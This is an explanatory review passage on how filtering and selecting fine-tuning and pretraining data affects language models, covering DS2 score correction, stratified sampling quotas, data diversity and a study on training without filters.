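Selecting training data on one measure can change how a model answers in settings unrelated to the developer's goal. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on various selections of 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. A model trained on the longest conversations scored 23.0 on TyDiQA, a multilingual reading comprehension test, while models trained on random examples averaged 61.1. The models did about equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. TyDiQA scores answers by the words they share with a reference answer, so the model trained on the longest conversations may have known the answers but given them in long responses that scored poorly.

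There is also evidence that varied fine-tuning data improve models. Li, Li and colleagues (*From Macro to Micro*, 2025) collected 117,000 prompts and had one model write all the responses, to keep quality roughly constant. They built fine-tuning sets of equal size that differed in variety. An LLM rater compared answers from models trained on these sets with those from a model trained on random examples.

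| What varied (30,000 examples) | Change in score from least to most varied |
|---|---|
| Topics of the prompts | +1.5 |
| Topics of the responses | +0.6 |
| Words in the prompts | −1.8 |
| Words in the responses | +10.1 |

"Variety" therefore covers several properties too, and more of it doesn't always help. There are two reasons to be cautious about the large gain from varied words in responses. Longer responses contain more distinct words, and LLM raters may favour length. The rater was also the model that had written all the training responses. A filter that narrows vocabulary might do harm, but Li and colleagues didn't test quality filters, and they measured how good the answers were, not how varied they were.

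Studies such as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examine how similar language models' answers are, but finished models have gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and usually preference training, so the similarity can't be traced to a filter at one of these stages. The experiments on Olmo 3's values trained models on selected halves of datasets, but they measured which values prevailed on average, and that can change without the range of answers narrowing.

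A direct test of how fine-tuning filters affect variety is still missing. Researchers would train one model on the examples that a quality filter keeps and another on a random selection of the same size from the same pool. They would then ask both models the same open-ended questions many times and compare the range of opinions, dialects and styles in the answers. Repeating the test with filters that use one criterion and filters that use several would show whether extra criteria narrow that range further.

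### Correcting scores and adding diversity

The method that Pang and colleagues propose, DS2, tries to correct the rater's errors and then adds a step for diversity. It describes the errors in a table of probabilities, the score transition matrix:

T(i, j) = P(the rater gives score j | the true score is i)

Nobody knows the true scores, so DS2 estimates the table from similar examples. It assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours in meaning have the same true score. If the rater gives them 5, 2 and 2, at least one score must be wrong. Knowing how often such patterns occur across the pool is enough to estimate the table. DS2 then changes the scores that agree least with their neighbours' scores. Finally, it ranks the examples by corrected score and breaks ties in favour of those far from their neighbours.

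The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five benchmarks after training on 10,000 examples selected by each method. The model scored 57.4 with randomly selected examples and 57.7 with the full pool.

| Rater | Top scores only | Diversity step added | Scores also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

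Selecting examples by raw score alone gained only about a point over random selection. Favoring unusual examples then added 1.1 to 2.1 points, and correcting the scores added another 0.4 to 1.2, so diversity helped more than correction, at least in this pool.

If a rater marks down every text in some dialect, and those texts are each other's nearest neighbours, their low scores will agree and DS2's correction will not detect an error. A well-written text with an unusual opinion could lose points because the more ordinary texts around it scored lower. The diversity step can't fix this because it only chooses among examples with the same corrected score. Pang and colleagues report benchmark results but did not test the range of viewpoints or dialects.

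### Sampling within categories

Selecting examples within categories prevents a rater from replacing one kind of task with another. In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) sort fine-tuning examples into seven categories, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and set a quota for each. The quality raters also differ by category. For example, a reward model checks each step of a mathematical solution, while another rater checks whether a piece of writing follows the user's instructions. Within a category, the method groups examples by meaning and takes the best one from most groups, skipping groups whose best example scores poorly.

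Across five base models and 13 benchmarks, 100,000 examples chosen this way gave better average results than the full pool of 707,000. With one of the models, 50,000 were enough. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers drew from a pool dominated by two categories. Deita, which checks for similar examples as well as scoring quality and complexity, made that imbalance worse. The quotas restored the balance, but the resulting model was no better than one trained on random examples. Mirza and colleagues tested only one such pool, so this is weak evidence against balancing.

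Quotas would work well against the topic effects in Gururangan and colleagues' exam essays, because choosing the best essays on each question would stop the advertising essays from crowding out the rest. Quotas would protect dialects and political views less well, since these would need labels of their own. Someone would have to decide which groups to count and what share each should have, and a classifier assigning the labels could make the same mistakes as the quality rater.

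### Keeping all the data

For pretraining, the simplest remedy may eventually be not to filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of raw web text with training on what remained after each of five common filters, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, predicted three test collections best if they were trained on all the text. The test collections were fairly clean web, educational and synthetic texts, which should have favoured the filtered data.

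Large models, with 330 million parameters, eventually benefited even from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The paper suggests that a large model can keep different kinds of text apart and learn from each, while a small one confuses them.

Larger pools need larger models and more passes over the data before filtering loses its advantage. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated from pools of at most 10 billion tokens and made the estimate for only one of the filters. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

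This argument doesn't carry over easily to fine-tuning. A pretrained model can usually tell from the start of a document what kind of text will follow. It can't do this at the first word, where the model trained with scrambled documents lost its advantage. A fine-tuned model faces a similar problem with every prompt. If the training data answer similar questions sometimes well and sometimes badly, the model can't tell from a new question which kind of answer to produce, and more compute will only help it reproduce the mixture.
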